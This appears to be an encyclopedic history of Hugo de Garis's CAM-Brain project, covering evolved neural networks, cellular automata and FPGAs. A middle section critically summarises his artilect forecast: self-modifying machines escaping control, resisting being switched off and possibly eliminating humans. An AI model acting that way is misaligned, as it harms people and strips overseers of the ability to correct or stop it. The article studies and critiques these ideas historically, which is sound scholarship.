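# The CAM-Brain project and Hugo de Garis's forecast of an artilect war

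## Background: evolved neural networks, cellular automata and reprogrammable chips

The CAM-Brain project tried to build an artificial brain from small neural circuits evolved by a computer rather than designed by a person. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher, led it from 1993 until it ended in 2001, first in Japan and then in Belgium. He wanted a billion artificial neurons running by the end, but the project did not produce a working brain. During those years he also forecast that machines descended from this kind of work would lead to a war that killed billions of people.

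*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) defines an artificial brain as a collection of tens of thousands or more neural circuits, called modules, which are evolved separately and then connected by people according to their own plan. The definition does not require a particular level of intelligence.

Most of the work took place at ATR, the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute near Kyoto, where de Garis headed the Brain Builder Group until February 2000. Genobyte, a company founded by the engineer Michael Korkin in Boulder, Colorado, in 1997, built the project's special computer under contract to ATR. Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, hired de Garis when he left Japan.

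The "CAM" in CAM-Brain stands for "cellular automata machine". The project combined four older ideas: cellular automata, artificial neurons, genetic algorithms and reprogrammable chips.

### Artificial neurons

De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, describe the usual kind of artificial neuron. It multiplies each incoming signal Sᵢ by a weight Wᵢ and adds up the products. If the sum, ΣSᵢWᵢ, is greater than a threshold T, the neuron fires, and the strength of its output depends on how far the sum exceeds T.

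A neuron with three inputs might have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 and a threshold of 1. Signals of strength 1 on the first two inputs add up to 1.1, so the neuron fires. Adding the same signal on the third input lowers the sum to 0.7, and the neuron does not fire. If the third weight is changed to −0.05, the sum with all three signals is 1.05, and the neuron fires in both cases. Changing a weight can thus change the neuron's behaviour without changing its wiring, which is why building a useful network is largely a matter of finding good weights. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed an even simpler neuron in 1943. As O'Reilly's *Introduction to Artificial Neural Networks* explains, its inputs and output are either on or off, and it switches on when enough of its inputs are on.

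Since 1986, the standard way to find a network's weights has been backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In its ordinary form, it requires someone to supply the right output for each input. When simulated legs are being trained to walk, nobody knows the right signal for every joint at every instant, but anyone can measure how far the legs got, so a method that needs only a score would work better.

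Neural networks of the time were small. De Garis and Korkin put most of those in 1993 at tens to hundreds of neurons, and Bioprocess Online gave a few hundred as the usual number in 1999. Both figures come from accounts of a machine that was supposed to have far more neurons, so an independent example is useful. ALVINN, a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, took in an image of 30 by 32 points and passed it through 5 hidden neurons to 30 output neurons. It had 995 units counting the image points, or 35 counting only the units that sum their inputs. A billion neurons is about a million times the larger number. But ALVINN steered the van at up to 20 miles an hour with only 35 neurons, so a neuron count is a poor guide to what a network can do.

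### Genetic algorithms

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, first described genetic algorithms in the 1960s. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the simple form. The program starts with a population of random bit strings, called chromosomes, each of which encodes a candidate solution to a problem. A fitness function scores each chromosome on how well it solves the problem. The program then picks pairs of parents, with better odds for the fitter ones, and usually cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps their tails (crossover). It also occasionally flips a random bit (mutation). When there are enough children, they replace the old population and the cycle repeats.

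*A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, from the Virginia high school TJHSST, works through an example from David Goldberg's textbook that searches for the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, or 11111 in binary, so it is easy to see where the search goes right or wrong. The starting population is four strings of five binary digits, chosen by coin toss, and each string's fitness is the square of the number it represents.

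| Start | Fitness | First generation | Fitness | Second generation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 (13) | 169 | 01100 (12) | 144 | 11011 (27) | 729 |
| 11000 (24) | 576 | 11001 (25) | 625 | 11001 (25) | 625 |
| 01000 (8) | 64 | 11011 (27) | 729 | 11010 (26) | 676 |
| 10011 (19) | 361 | 10000 (16) | 256 | 10001 (17) | 289 |
| Total | 1,170 | | 1,754 | | 2,319 |

At the start, 11000 has 49% of the total fitness, so four spins of a roulette wheel weighted by fitness should pick it about twice. In Goldberg's run, the spins pick it twice and never pick 01000. One copy of 11000 swaps its last bit with 01101, which produces 11001 and 01100. The other copy swaps its last three bits with 10011, which produces 11011 and 10000. The highest value rises from 24 to 27 in one round because 11011 combines the good first two bits of 11000 with the good last three bits of 10011.

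Goldberg's example stops there, but another generation can show a limit of crossover. Suppose the wheel now picks 11011 twice, 11001 and 10000 once each, and drops 01100, the weakest. One copy of 11011 crosses with 11001, which produces the same two strings again. The other swaps its last bit with 10000, which gives 11010 and 10001. The total rises again, to 2,319, but the best string is still 27. Crossover can no longer improve it, because the discarded 01100 was the only string with a 1 in the third position.

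Only mutation can flip the third bit of 11011, which would produce 11111 and the maximum score of 961. But at Mitchell's typical rate of one flip per thousand bits, a mutation would occur anywhere in a population of twenty bits only about once in fifty generations. This is why practical applications use larger populations and run for many generations, which Mitchell puts at 50 to 500 or more.

With five bits, one could try all 32 strings. The method is meant for problems with too many strings to try. Mitchell describes a robot that has to find its way out of a room in 100 moves, with two bits for each move (forward, backward, left or right). The chromosome is 200 bits long, which allows about 10⁶⁰ different routes. The fitness is how close to the exit the robot ends up. Nobody has to understand why a good route is good, and this was much of the attraction for de Garis. In *"CAM-BRAIN" ATR's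 Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he argued that the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant as long as the scores keep rising, though he granted that the products tend to be black boxes.

To breed a neural network this way, one can write its weights as a bit string. In *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, Montana and Davis (1989) did better with a genetic algorithm than with backpropagation at classifying sonar images. But *Training of Neural Networks by means of Genetic Algorithms* reports "rather limited success" in the field as a whole, and cites Whitley's 1991 claim that the method would not work well on layered networks whose weights took up more than 300 bits.

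Whitley attributed the limit to the fact that many different bit strings can encode the same network. If two hidden neurons are exchanged, along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but its bit string looks quite different. Crossing two good strings that list their neurons in different orders may therefore produce a child with two copies of one neuron and none of another. At eight bits per weight, 300 bits can encode only 37 weights, while ALVINN had 4,950. Whether or not the limit was really 300 bits, de Garis planned to evolve small modules and have people join them, rather than encode a billion neurons on one chromosome.

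### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which is in one of a limited number of states. At every tick of a clock all the cells change together, and each follows the same fixed rule, which depends only on the cell's own neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* (2012) illustrates this with a row of students who may or may not wear a hat to class. A student wears one to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates on either side is wearing one now. Write 1 for a hat and 0 for none, start with a single hat in the middle, and the first five classes look like this:

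```
000010000
000101000
001000100
010101010
100000001
```

On a longer row, the pattern forms triangles inside triangles, although the rule doesn't refer to triangles. There are only 256 possible rules for a row of two-state cells in which each cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours. At least one of them, Rule 110, can in principle carry out any computation. John von Neumann, who founded the subject, had already shown the same for a two-dimensional automaton with 29 states that could also copy itself. These results show what is possible given a suitable starting pattern, but they don't help in finding one.

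A grid can also hold something like a nerve. Under one of the rules that de Garis wrote out in 1996, a cell in state 1 with a 5 on its left and 2s on its other three sides becomes a 5 at the next tick. In a line of 1s between two walls of 2s, closed at its right end by another 2, this rule moves a 5 from the second-to-last cell into the last, as a signal travels along a fibre. Earlier in the line, the cell's right-hand neighbour is a 1, so those steps need a different rule, and yet another has to clear the 5 from the cell it has left. A designer who wants fibres that branch, collide and add up their signals has to write a rule for every local arrangement that can occur. With ten states and five cells to consider (the cell itself and its four neighbours), there are 100,000 arrangements.

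### Chips that a bit string configures

The wiring of an ordinary chip is fixed at the factory, but the user of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can choose its circuit by loading a string of bits. Xilinx, founded in 1984, introduced the first FPGA, the XC2064. In *Reverse-engineering the first FPGA chip, the XC2064*, Shirriff (2020) worked out from photographs of the silicon how the bits configure the circuit.

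The XC2064 has 64 logic blocks in an eight-by-eight grid, with wires running between them. Each block contains a lookup table, made of eight bits of memory and a selector. Three input signals have eight possible combinations, from 000 to 111, and each combination selects one of the stored bits as the output. If the stored bits are 00000001, the block outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which is a logical AND. If they are 01101001, it outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. The table can implement any function of three inputs. Other bits control the wiring. Each sits beside a transistor that acts as a switch, and its value determines whether two wires are connected. The whole configuration memory is a grid of 160 by 71 bits, or 11,360 in total, and loading different bits into it changes the chip's circuit.

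De Garis and Korkin add that chips that store their configuration in static RAM, a common type of memory, can be reprogrammed an unlimited number of times. Engineers value this because it lets them correct mistakes.

### Breeding circuits on a chip

A genetic algorithm needs bit strings and a way to score them. An FPGA turns a bit string into a working circuit whose behaviour can be measured, so the string that configures the chip can serve as the chromosome. The algorithm loads each string in the population, tests the resulting circuit, and breeds from the best. De Garis heard about FPGAs on a visit to George Mason University in Virginia in the summer of 1992, saw that circuits could be evolved this way, and began promoting the idea under the name "evolvable hardware". He had a practical reason to be excited, because his evolved networks ran in software on a Macintosh, where each new network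 slowed the simulation further and the limit was a dozen or so. In Times Higher Education, he reckoned that 99 per cent of mutations make a circuit worse, so a breeder has to test a great many circuits quickly.

Some FPGAs are unsuitable because the strings are random, at least at first, and a random string can damage the chip. Shirriff points out that connecting two signals to the same input of the XC2064 would short them together. A later Xilinx family, the XC6200, became the field's favourite. All its internal connections ran one way, so no configuration could harm it. Xilinx also published its architecture, and users could rewrite a few bits without reloading the rest.

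Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex was the first person to evolve a circuit directly on an FPGA. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a ten-by-ten corner of an XC6200-series chip, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. A clock to time the signal would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed none, and the chip's cells respond in a few nanoseconds, around a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat. The population began as fifty random strings, none of which could do the task. After 220 generations the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800 the only remaining fault was rapid glitches in the output, and the last of these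 disappeared at around generation 4,100.

Thompson's success depended heavily on how the circuits were scored. Earlier attempts failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1, so a slightly better circuit scored no higher than a bad one. The successful version measured the average output voltage for each tone and rewarded the difference. Even then, Thompson had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that merely passed its input through would score zero, because otherwise the population got stuck on such circuits. *Using Genetic Algorithm in the Evolutionary Design of Sequential Logic Circuits* (2011) rather optimistically claims that with a correctly designed fitness function the algorithm can find the best configuration by itself. *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) describes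 a much easier search, with 125 strings of only 40 bits that set four parameters of a circuit engineers had already designed. Even so, that algorithm also usually got stuck on second-rate solutions if too many of the best strings passed unchanged into the next generation.

Hardware also does not make every search fast, because the time needed to test each circuit limits how much a chip can speed up evolution. Thompson's run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing circuits on tones for five seconds each. Loading the strings took almost no time.

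Only 32 of the finished circuit's 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson froze them. They were probably acting on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made errors when the chip was much hotter or colder than it had been during evolution. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another hundred generations of evolution repaired it. Harding, Miller and Rietman's *Evolution in Materio* describes an oscillator that another group evolved on an FPGA and that changed frequency when loaded onto a second chip of the same type.

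Thompson wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon could physically do. But a brain made of thousands of modules needs parts that behave the same wherever they run, so de Garis's project used the chips more conventionally. They ran the rules of a cellular automaton in step with a clock, and the neural circuits grew inside the automaton. These circuits can't exploit stray physical effects as Thompson's did, but they behave the same after being stored in memory, copied or wired to other circuits.

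## 1989 to 1993: the first artilect warning and the plan for a billion neurons

De Garis published his warning about artificial brains in the summer of 1989, before he had tried to build one. He learned what an FPGA was three years later, and Genobyte delivered its first machine to ATR ten years after the warning. He was a doctoral student when he published it. In *The Artilect War*, De Garis (2001) says that he left Australia with degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, worked with computers in industry until it bored him, and went back to university in Brussels at 40 to study artificial intelligence.

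De Garis (1989) gave the warning in *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article in AI Magazine. He forecast that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations AI researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. The main question in 21st-century world politics would then probably be who or what should be the dominant species. He called the new machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects", and asked for a world conference to discuss them. The rest of the issue, *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989), covered more practical subjects, including how far expert systems could go and a prize for the chess computer Deep Thought.

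In May 1989 he also wrote a version for philosophers that sets out the reasoning in more detail. The Belgian journal *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published it the next year.

### Machines that experiment on themselves

*The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) begins by comparing AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. De Garis writes that very few physicists, just after the news that uranium atoms could split, thought hard about what a nuclear age would be like or about a war that might kill billions. He feared that AI researchers were now making the same mistake with connectionism, the revival of neural network research in the 1980s. He also thought artilects could be worse than bombs, because a bomb is stupid and people decide what happens to it.

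He says that a growing number of specialists took the prospect seriously, but one of the three works he cites for this is his own article. His numbers are also imprecise and differ between publications. In the philosophy paper, he expects computers with "millions if not billions" of artificial neurons within one or two generations, far fewer than the human brain's total, which he puts at about a trillion. In the magazine article, he expects brain-sized machines within one generation.

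The argument doesn't depend much on these numbers. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, and an artilect could add as many components as it liked, whereas genes fix the layout of a human brain. Most importantly, an artilect could experiment on its own structure, keep the changes that worked, and use its improved intelligence to find the next ones. At some point the process would accelerate sharply, and artilects would see people as people see mice. The British mathematician I. J. Good had described much the same feedback in 1965.

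De Garis calls these experiments "Darwinian" because he expects them to be partly random, and he thinks this randomness means built-in rules would not protect anyone. The best-known rules of this kind, Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Engineers might give an artilect such a code to start with, but the code would be part of the machine's structure, so random changes to that structure might alter the code too. People would not be intelligent enough to check the changes in advance.

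De Garis gives a partial answer to the objection that the artilect could check changes to itself and reject any that made it care less about people. He argues that every machine must have a top level in its design that evaluates changes to everything below it, and that nothing evaluates the top level. If the artilect alters that level too, it has no standard left for calling the result better or worse. The same problem arises in evolution, where the standard is survival, and de Garis thinks artilects might have to use that standard too.

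However, survival weeds out bad designs only if they die, and an artilect could be immortal. The product of a failed experiment might not let its makers switch it off. De Garis sees three possibilities: artilects limit their experiments and stagnate, newer artilects replace older ones, or a growing population leaves for space in search of resources. If materials ran short on Earth, artilects whose "moral circuits" had changed might decide to get rid of the inferior species that consumed the most. He points out that people kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms, and that human morality is only a product of evolution.

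Part of this is true by definition. De Garis accepts that people will build intelligent machines that stay obedient, but he does not count them as artilects, and he says that an artilect is "by definition" beyond human control. So he has not shown that very intelligent machines in general would escape control. He does show that if a machine rewrites itself at random, including the parts that make it care about people, nobody can rely on it to go on caring. That seems right, but it leaves open why anyone would build such a machine.

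De Garis sees military rivalry as the main reason the research would not be stopped. He expects the technology to take 20 to 50 years from 1989, arriving between 2009 and 2039, and doubts that a world state able to enforce a ban would exist by then. Without one, each military power would argue that it could not stop in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and the funding would continue until it was too late.

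This explains why research would continue, but it explains less well why anyone would let the machines alter themselves, since an army presumably wants robots that obey. Elsewhere in the paper, de Garis describes how quickly machines that redesign themselves could improve. If they improve much faster than machines that engineers redesign, an army that forbids self-modification will fall behind, but de Garis does not connect this speed to the arms race.

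He also expects some people to want free artilects for their own sake. He calls them Cosmists, because he thinks advanced artilects would not stay long on a "provincial little planet" and would move out into the cosmos. He calls their opponents, who want humans to remain dominant on Earth, "Terras", which he later changed to Terrans. He compares the two camps to capitalists and communists and expects their conflict to become planetary and military. He does not estimate in the philosophy paper how many people the conflict would kill. He mentions billions of dead there only in a comparison with nuclear war, and argued later that a war between Cosmists and Terrans would reach that scale.

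### The ways out

In 1990 de Garis still thought the conflict might be avoidable. He wrote that the artilect question alone was a strong reason to set up a skeleton world government within a generation, and he hoped that global telecommunications and a common world language would make this less naive than it sounded. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a world state strong enough to enforce a ban on artilects would probably not exist in time. A skeleton government might be easier to set up than a full one, but a ban would need inspectors and some way to punish cheating.

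De Garis then supposes that the world has agreed on a ban or a moratorium, and asks whether it should last forever. He suggests that humanity may have a duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. So a ban might stop the machines for a while, but it would not end the disagreement, and the Cosmists would have a moral reason to break it.

His last suggestion is to send the Cosmists and their technicians to a distant planet, where they could build artilects and bear the consequences. De Garis himself objects that the artilects might come back, and that they would be clever enough to get past any defences the Terras had put up. By 2001 he was writing that he could find no realistic way out.

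### Walking legs and Lizzy

None of this was based on de Garis's own experiments, which were only starting. He began evolving neural networks in about 1989, and they had at most 16 neurons.

Each neuron sent its signal to all 16 neurons, including itself, so a network had 16 × 16 = 256 connections. Each connection had a weight between −1 and +1, which de Garis wrote as 8 bits, so the chromosome describing the whole network was a string of 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits.

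Connecting everything to everything lets a network produce signals that change over time, even when nothing outside it is changing. Two neurons are enough to show how. Suppose that each simply passes on the sum of its weighted inputs, without a threshold. Neuron 1 feeds neuron 2 with a weight of 1, neuron 2 feeds neuron 1 with a weight of −1, and neither feeds itself. If neuron 1 starts at 1 and neuron 2 at 0, the signals run as follows:

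| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

After four steps the network returns to its starting state, and each neuron has gone from 1 to −1 and back. A leg needs a signal like this to move forward and back. With 16 neurons the possible rhythms are much more complicated, and nobody has to work out the weights that produce a useful one.

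In the example in *The Artilect War*, the computer generates 100 random strings, builds a network from each and starts them all with the same signals. Each network's outputs control the angles of four lines that form a pair of stick legs on the screen. Its fitness is the distance the legs walk in a fixed time. After hundreds of generations, the legs walk quite well. De Garis says it took "a few tricks" to get this to work.

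As far as de Garis knew, he was the first person to evolve networks whose outputs changed over time. He presented the walking legs at a conference in Stockholm in August 1990, the year before a rival team, Randall Beer and John Gallagher of Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, issued a report on evolving dynamical networks.

The results greatly encouraged de Garis, who wrote in 1996 that virtually every network he had tried to evolve had evolved successfully. His chromosomes were about seven times longer than the 300 bits at which Whitley expected the method to stop working well for layered networks. But his networks were not layered, and his tasks may have been easy to solve, since many different gaits will move a pair of legs forward.

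He then reasoned that a different set of weights could produce a different behaviour, and tried this on a simulated four-legged creature named Lizzy. In *Genetic Programming*, Damerow describes it as a lizard-like wire frame with a V-shaped antenna. Lizzy could walk straight, turn left, turn right, peck at food and mate, with a separate module for each behaviour. To change from walking to turning, de Garis cut off the walking module's inputs and fed its outputs into the turning module, so the movement continued smoothly.

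To control when Lizzy switched from one action to another, de Garis evolved two more kinds of module. Detector modules responded to the strength of a signal, its frequency, or the difference in strength between two signals. Decision modules applied rules such as "if the first signal is above this level and the second is below that one, start this action". With all three kinds of module, Lizzy could approach prey and eat it, approach a mate, or turn away from a predator and flee.

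A person decided what Lizzy should be able to do, divided it into small jobs and chose how to score each one, and the genetic algorithm found the weights. All the later work followed this pattern. De Garis thought a large enough collection of such modules would deserve to be called an artificial brain. Lizzy had about a dozen modules, with fewer than 200 neurons in all, and existed in a simulation where its designer had also decided what a predator's signal was like.

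Each module needed up to 256 multiplications at every step, so a dozen were enough to slow his Macintosh. Evolving the modules was a bigger problem, because a population of 100 over 200 generations means 20,000 test walks for each module. If each test took a second, one module would take about five and a half hours, and a thousand would take about 230 days of continuous computing.

### Who founded evolvable hardware?

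De Garis finished his doctorate in January 1992 and went to Japan as a postdoctoral fellow at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba. He was already looking for a faster medium. Damerow's summary of his 1991 paper covers a second project, in which a genetic algorithm bred rules for a cellular automaton so that a patch of living cells would grow into a triangle. The best result overlapped the triangle by 93 per cent. He planned to move on to three-dimensional shapes like human babies, and to grow electronic circuits in hardware he called "Darwin Machines", though he did not yet know what such a machine could be made of.

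When de Garis visited George Mason University that summer, an electronic engineer told him about FPGAs. He imagined a second circuit beside the chip to score each configuration, so that the whole search would run at electronic speed.

Speeding up the circuit does not help much if it has to control a robot that takes a minute to cross a room, so de Garis proposed simulating the robot's surroundings electronically on the same chip. Thompson identified two difficulties with this proposal in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995). It is very hard to simulate how a robot interacts with the real world well enough, especially if the robot can see. Also, a circuit that evolved in a speeded-up simulation has to run more slowly in the real world, or its commands will come too fast.

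After years of promoting evolvable hardware, de Garis wrote in 2001, "I feel I am the father of this field". The claim is partly justified. Thompson credits him with the terms researchers used for the field's two main methods, "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" evolution. In extrinsic evolution, a computer simulates the circuits and only the winner goes onto a chip, while in intrinsic evolution every candidate runs on the real chip.

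The idea of using a chip's configuration bits as a chromosome predates de Garis. In *A Phylogenetic, Ontogenetic, and Epigenetic View of Bio-Inspired Hardware Systems*, Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues (1997) trace it to Wirt Atmar and name de Garis and Tetsuya Higuchi's group as more recent proposers. Atmar's doctoral thesis dates from 1976, nearly a decade before the first FPGA.

De Garis is harder to separate from Higuchi, who worked at the same laboratory in Tsukuba. They and four colleagues wrote a paper for a 1992 conference that presented the evolution of hardware as a first step towards a Darwin Machine. Higuchi's name comes first and de Garis's fifth, but "Darwin Machine" was de Garis's phrase. So they were working together at the start, and it is unclear from the paper who persuaded whom. Higuchi's group went on to breed designs for small programmable logic chips, simpler than FPGAs.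 Sipper and colleagues class this as evolution in software, because the computer did all the testing.

Thompson made the idea work in real hardware. In 1995 he reported the first evolved hardware controller for a real robot, which had two wheels and learned to avoid the walls of an empty arena. He later did his two-tone experiment on an FPGA. De Garis therefore has a good claim to the field's vocabulary and much of its early publicity, a shared claim to its revival in 1992, and no claim to the original idea or the first evolved circuit on an FPGA. Sipper and colleagues, who were stricter than any of the claimants, wanted to reserve the term "evolvable hardware" for populations of machines that evolve without a goal set by people, which in 1997 they thought nobody had achieved.

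### A billion cells

In 1993 de Garis moved to ATR on a contract for seven or eight years. He began announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, around the time his contract would end, and other researchers laughed at him.

De Garis wanted to evolve brains directly in hardware eventually, but he considered the field too young and did not start with FPGAs. According to Sipper and colleagues, FPGA configurations ran to tens of thousands of bits, which made evolution practically impossible with the technology of the time, and many configurations were invalid. As a compromise, de Garis would grow his networks inside a cellular automaton and keep the automaton in ordinary computer memory, which was cheap.

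De Garis based the figure of a billion neurons on the memory of a workstation. One byte has 8 bits, so it can record any of 256 states, enough for one cell in the simple scheme he had in mind. A workstation could have a gigabyte of memory, or a billion bytes, so it could hold a billion cells. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis describes billions of cells as "more than enough for a billion neurons".

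A billion cells were not nearly enough for a billion neurons, because a neuron with its branching fibres takes up a great many cells. In 1994 de Garis allowed a million cells for a module of about 15 neurons. At that rate a gigabyte would hold only 15,000 neurons, and a billion neurons would need about 67,000 gigabytes. Even if memory had doubled every year from 1993 to 2001, one gigabyte would have grown to 256, enough for about 4 million neurons. De Garis was counting on more than ordinary progress, and by 1996 he thought the target would probably require a machine with nanoscale electronics.

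The first job he planned for the brain was much smaller: controlling about 1,000 behaviours in a "robot kitten". At a million cells per module, a gigabyte would hold 1,000 modules, one for each behaviour. That would leave no room for the detectors and decision modules that Lizzy had needed to choose between behaviours.

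## 1993 to 1998: growing neural circuits inside cellular automata

De Garis's first task at ATR, which took about three years, was to write rules that would make a cellular automaton grow a neural network and then run it. The rules worked, slowly, on an ordinary workstation, but there were too many of them for the fast machine he hoped to use. In 1996 Felix Gers, a young German researcher in his group, produced a much simpler model called CoDi, which the project used from then on.

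### Trails three cells wide

In the first model, a nerve fibre is a trail three cells wide on a flat grid. The two outer rows are walls, and signals move along the middle row.

Growth starts from a short trail. A series of growth signals moves down the middle, and each one takes effect when it reaches the end. De Garis used six signals: extend the trail, turn left, turn right, extend and branch left, extend and branch right, or split into a left and a right branch. He wrote the rules for these signals by hand, and the genetic algorithm changed only their sequence, which served as the chromosome. If a mutation turned an early "extend" into "turn left", everything that grew after it ended up somewhere else and ran into different trails, so a small change to the chromosome could rearrange much of the circuit.

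Each trail is either a dendrite, which carries signals towards a neuron, or an axon, which carries them away. Axons can be excitatory or inhibitory. When an axon and a dendrite meet, they form a synapse. After a few hundred ticks, no trail has room to grow. The growth signals then clear out of the network, and the signalling phase begins, in which the same trails carry neural signals.

These signals are whole numbers from −240 to +240. A signal keeps its value along an axon, and an inhibitory synapse reverses its sign. In the dendrite, the signal fades steadily with the distance to the neuron, so the distance acts as a weight and the network doesn't have to store one. If a signal loses 2 per cell of dendrite, for example, a signal of 100 arrives as 80 when it enters 10 cells from the neuron and as 20 when it enters 40 cells away. Evolution can change the weights by changing where the trails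 meet. De Garis considered this equivalent to the usual weighted sum. The equivalence is only rough if every signal loses the same amount per cell, because a signal of 50 that enters 10 cells away then keeps 60 per cent of its strength, while a signal of 100 keeps 80 per cent.

Collisions caused most of the trouble, because trails could meet in so many ways that de Garis thought writing the rules might take him years, and he became discouraged. He eventually made all trails grow on a grid with six-cell spacing and every growth signal lengthen its trail by the same amount. This greatly reduced the number of possible collisions. It also meant neural signals reached a junction at the same moment, so he did not need rules for signals that arrived slightly apart.

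Even so, the two-dimensional version took about 11,000 rules, some of them only for supporting tasks. Every junction in a dendrite needed a "gating cell" to turn signals towards the neuron, and marker cells had to travel through the finished network to set each gate's direction. Because some trails were longer than others, de Garis sent delay cells ahead of the markers so that the markers wouldn't pass before the synapses had formed.

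De Garis finished this flat version in the summer of 1994 and tried a few short experiments. The networks evolved to have more synapses, to put out a constant value, and to oscillate at a chosen frequency and strength, which took a full day on a Sun workstation. A simple retina of 16 neurons, which evolved even more slowly, reported the speed and direction of a line moving across it. De Garis describes these results without giving scores. He did not take the flat version very seriously, and regarded it as a way to check that the idea was feasible and to learn how to do it.

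### The third dimension

On a flat grid, two trails that cross must collide, so a neuron soon has no room to grow past its neighbours. In three dimensions, one trail can pass over another and reach distant parts of the grid. A brain made of many connected modules needs such long trails, so de Garis started on a three-dimensional version almost at once.

A trail in this version has a middle cell with four wall cells around it. "Left" and "right" do not work for a trail that can also go up and down, so de Garis gave each wall its own colour and wrote instructions such as "turn green". The 15 instructions comprise one to extend, four to turn, four to extend and branch, and six to split towards two of the four colours.

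De Garis gave two very different figures for the number of rules. *The Artilect War* puts it at roughly 60,000, after another two years of work. But in December 1995 he wrote that he had more than 140,000, and in April 1996 that the rules were almost complete and numbered over 160,000. The 1995 and 1996 figures, written at the time, are probably more accurate. Each rule also has to work whichever way the trail is pointing, and a cube can sit in 24 orientations, so 160,000 rules become nearly 4 million, and 60,000 would become 1.4 million.

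Just before writing the 1995 account, de Garis tested whether neurons in three dimensions would keep forming synapses if they had more space. He evolved pairs of neurons to form as many synapses as possible in four spaces, each twice the size of the one before. After ten generations, the best pairs had 51, 81, 116 and 235 synapses, so eight times the space gave 4.6 times the synapses. De Garis described this as roughly doubling each time, which slightly overstates the growth, but there was no sign of the crowding that had spoiled the two-dimensional version. He wrote that a bad result would have made the whole project doubtful.

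De Garis cared about the number of synapses because he expected more synapses to make circuits easier to evolve. If a neuron has hundreds of synapses, losing one hardly changes its behaviour, so a genetic algorithm can improve the circuit in small steps. The argument is sensible, but the test did not check it, because he had not yet finished the signalling phase in three dimensions and the neurons could not send signals through their synapses.

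### Too slow for a brain

On the workstation, a flat network of only four neurons took 3.4 minutes to grow and 3.2 minutes to test. A modest run of the genetic algorithm, with 10 chromosomes and 100 generations, requires growing and testing 1,000 networks, which would take 6,600 minutes, or 4.6 days.

ATR therefore acquired a CAM-8 in the autumn of 1994. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed this machine to run cellular automata. It cost about $40,000 and could update 200 million cells a second. De Garis calculated that it would need 50 seconds for the same 1,000 tests. In *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*, de Garis (1995) expected that it might be feasible to evolve nervous systems of a thousand neurons within a year or so and a million within five years.

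To get from there to a billion, he assumed that the speed and density of electronics would both double every two years. Each would increase 16-fold in eight years, so a machine built in 2001 would be 16 × 16 = 256 times as fast as the CAM-8. A hundred such machines could evolve a billion neurons in about two months. But this calculation is based on only 1,000 tests per module. The group later said its simpler circuits took up to 60,000 tests, and at that rate the work would take ten years.

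The rules also had to fit into the machine. The CAM-8 is fast because it looks up each new state in a table instead of working it out. The table has 16-bit addresses, which allow 65,536 entries. The 11,000 two-dimensional rules, each in four orientations, fit because they need only about 45,000 entries, but the three-dimensional version needs millions. In April 1996 Gers still thought he could find a way to run the three-dimensional version on the CAM-8, and other colleagues were trying to convert the two-dimensional rules for a different machine at the telephone company NTT.

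De Garis and colleagues later worked out how far the CAM-8 fell short, using the smaller modules of Gers's model. Such a module is a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells. Evolving one can take a population of 100 and 600 generations, or 60,000 circuits, and each circuit needs up to 1,000 ticks for its test:

60,000 × 13,824 × 1,000 ≈ 829 billion cell updates

829 billion ÷ 200 million per second ≈ 4,150 seconds, or 69 minutes

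At that rate, a simple "insect-like" brain of 10,000 modules would take about 480 days of continuous running, which they round to 500. With the million-cell modules de Garis had planned earlier, the same brain would take 95 years.

The CAM-8 would also be too slow to run the finished brain. Ten thousand modules contain 138 million cells, and the CAM-8 could update all of them only 1.4 times a second. To control a robot, the group wanted every module to go through 50 to 100 ticks, 10 to 20 times a second, or 500 to 2,000 ticks a second. They decided to aim for a machine 500 times as fast as the CAM-8, which would give about 700 ticks a second, towards the lower end of that range.

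### Collect and distribute

De Garis's colleague Jacqueline Signorini had already suggested a simpler model in 1995. She advised him to copy von Neumann's automaton, in which trails are only one cell wide and need no walls because each cell's state includes the direction in which its signal moves. She thought this would also do away with the lookup table. De Garis wrote that it might be a good job for his next graduate student.

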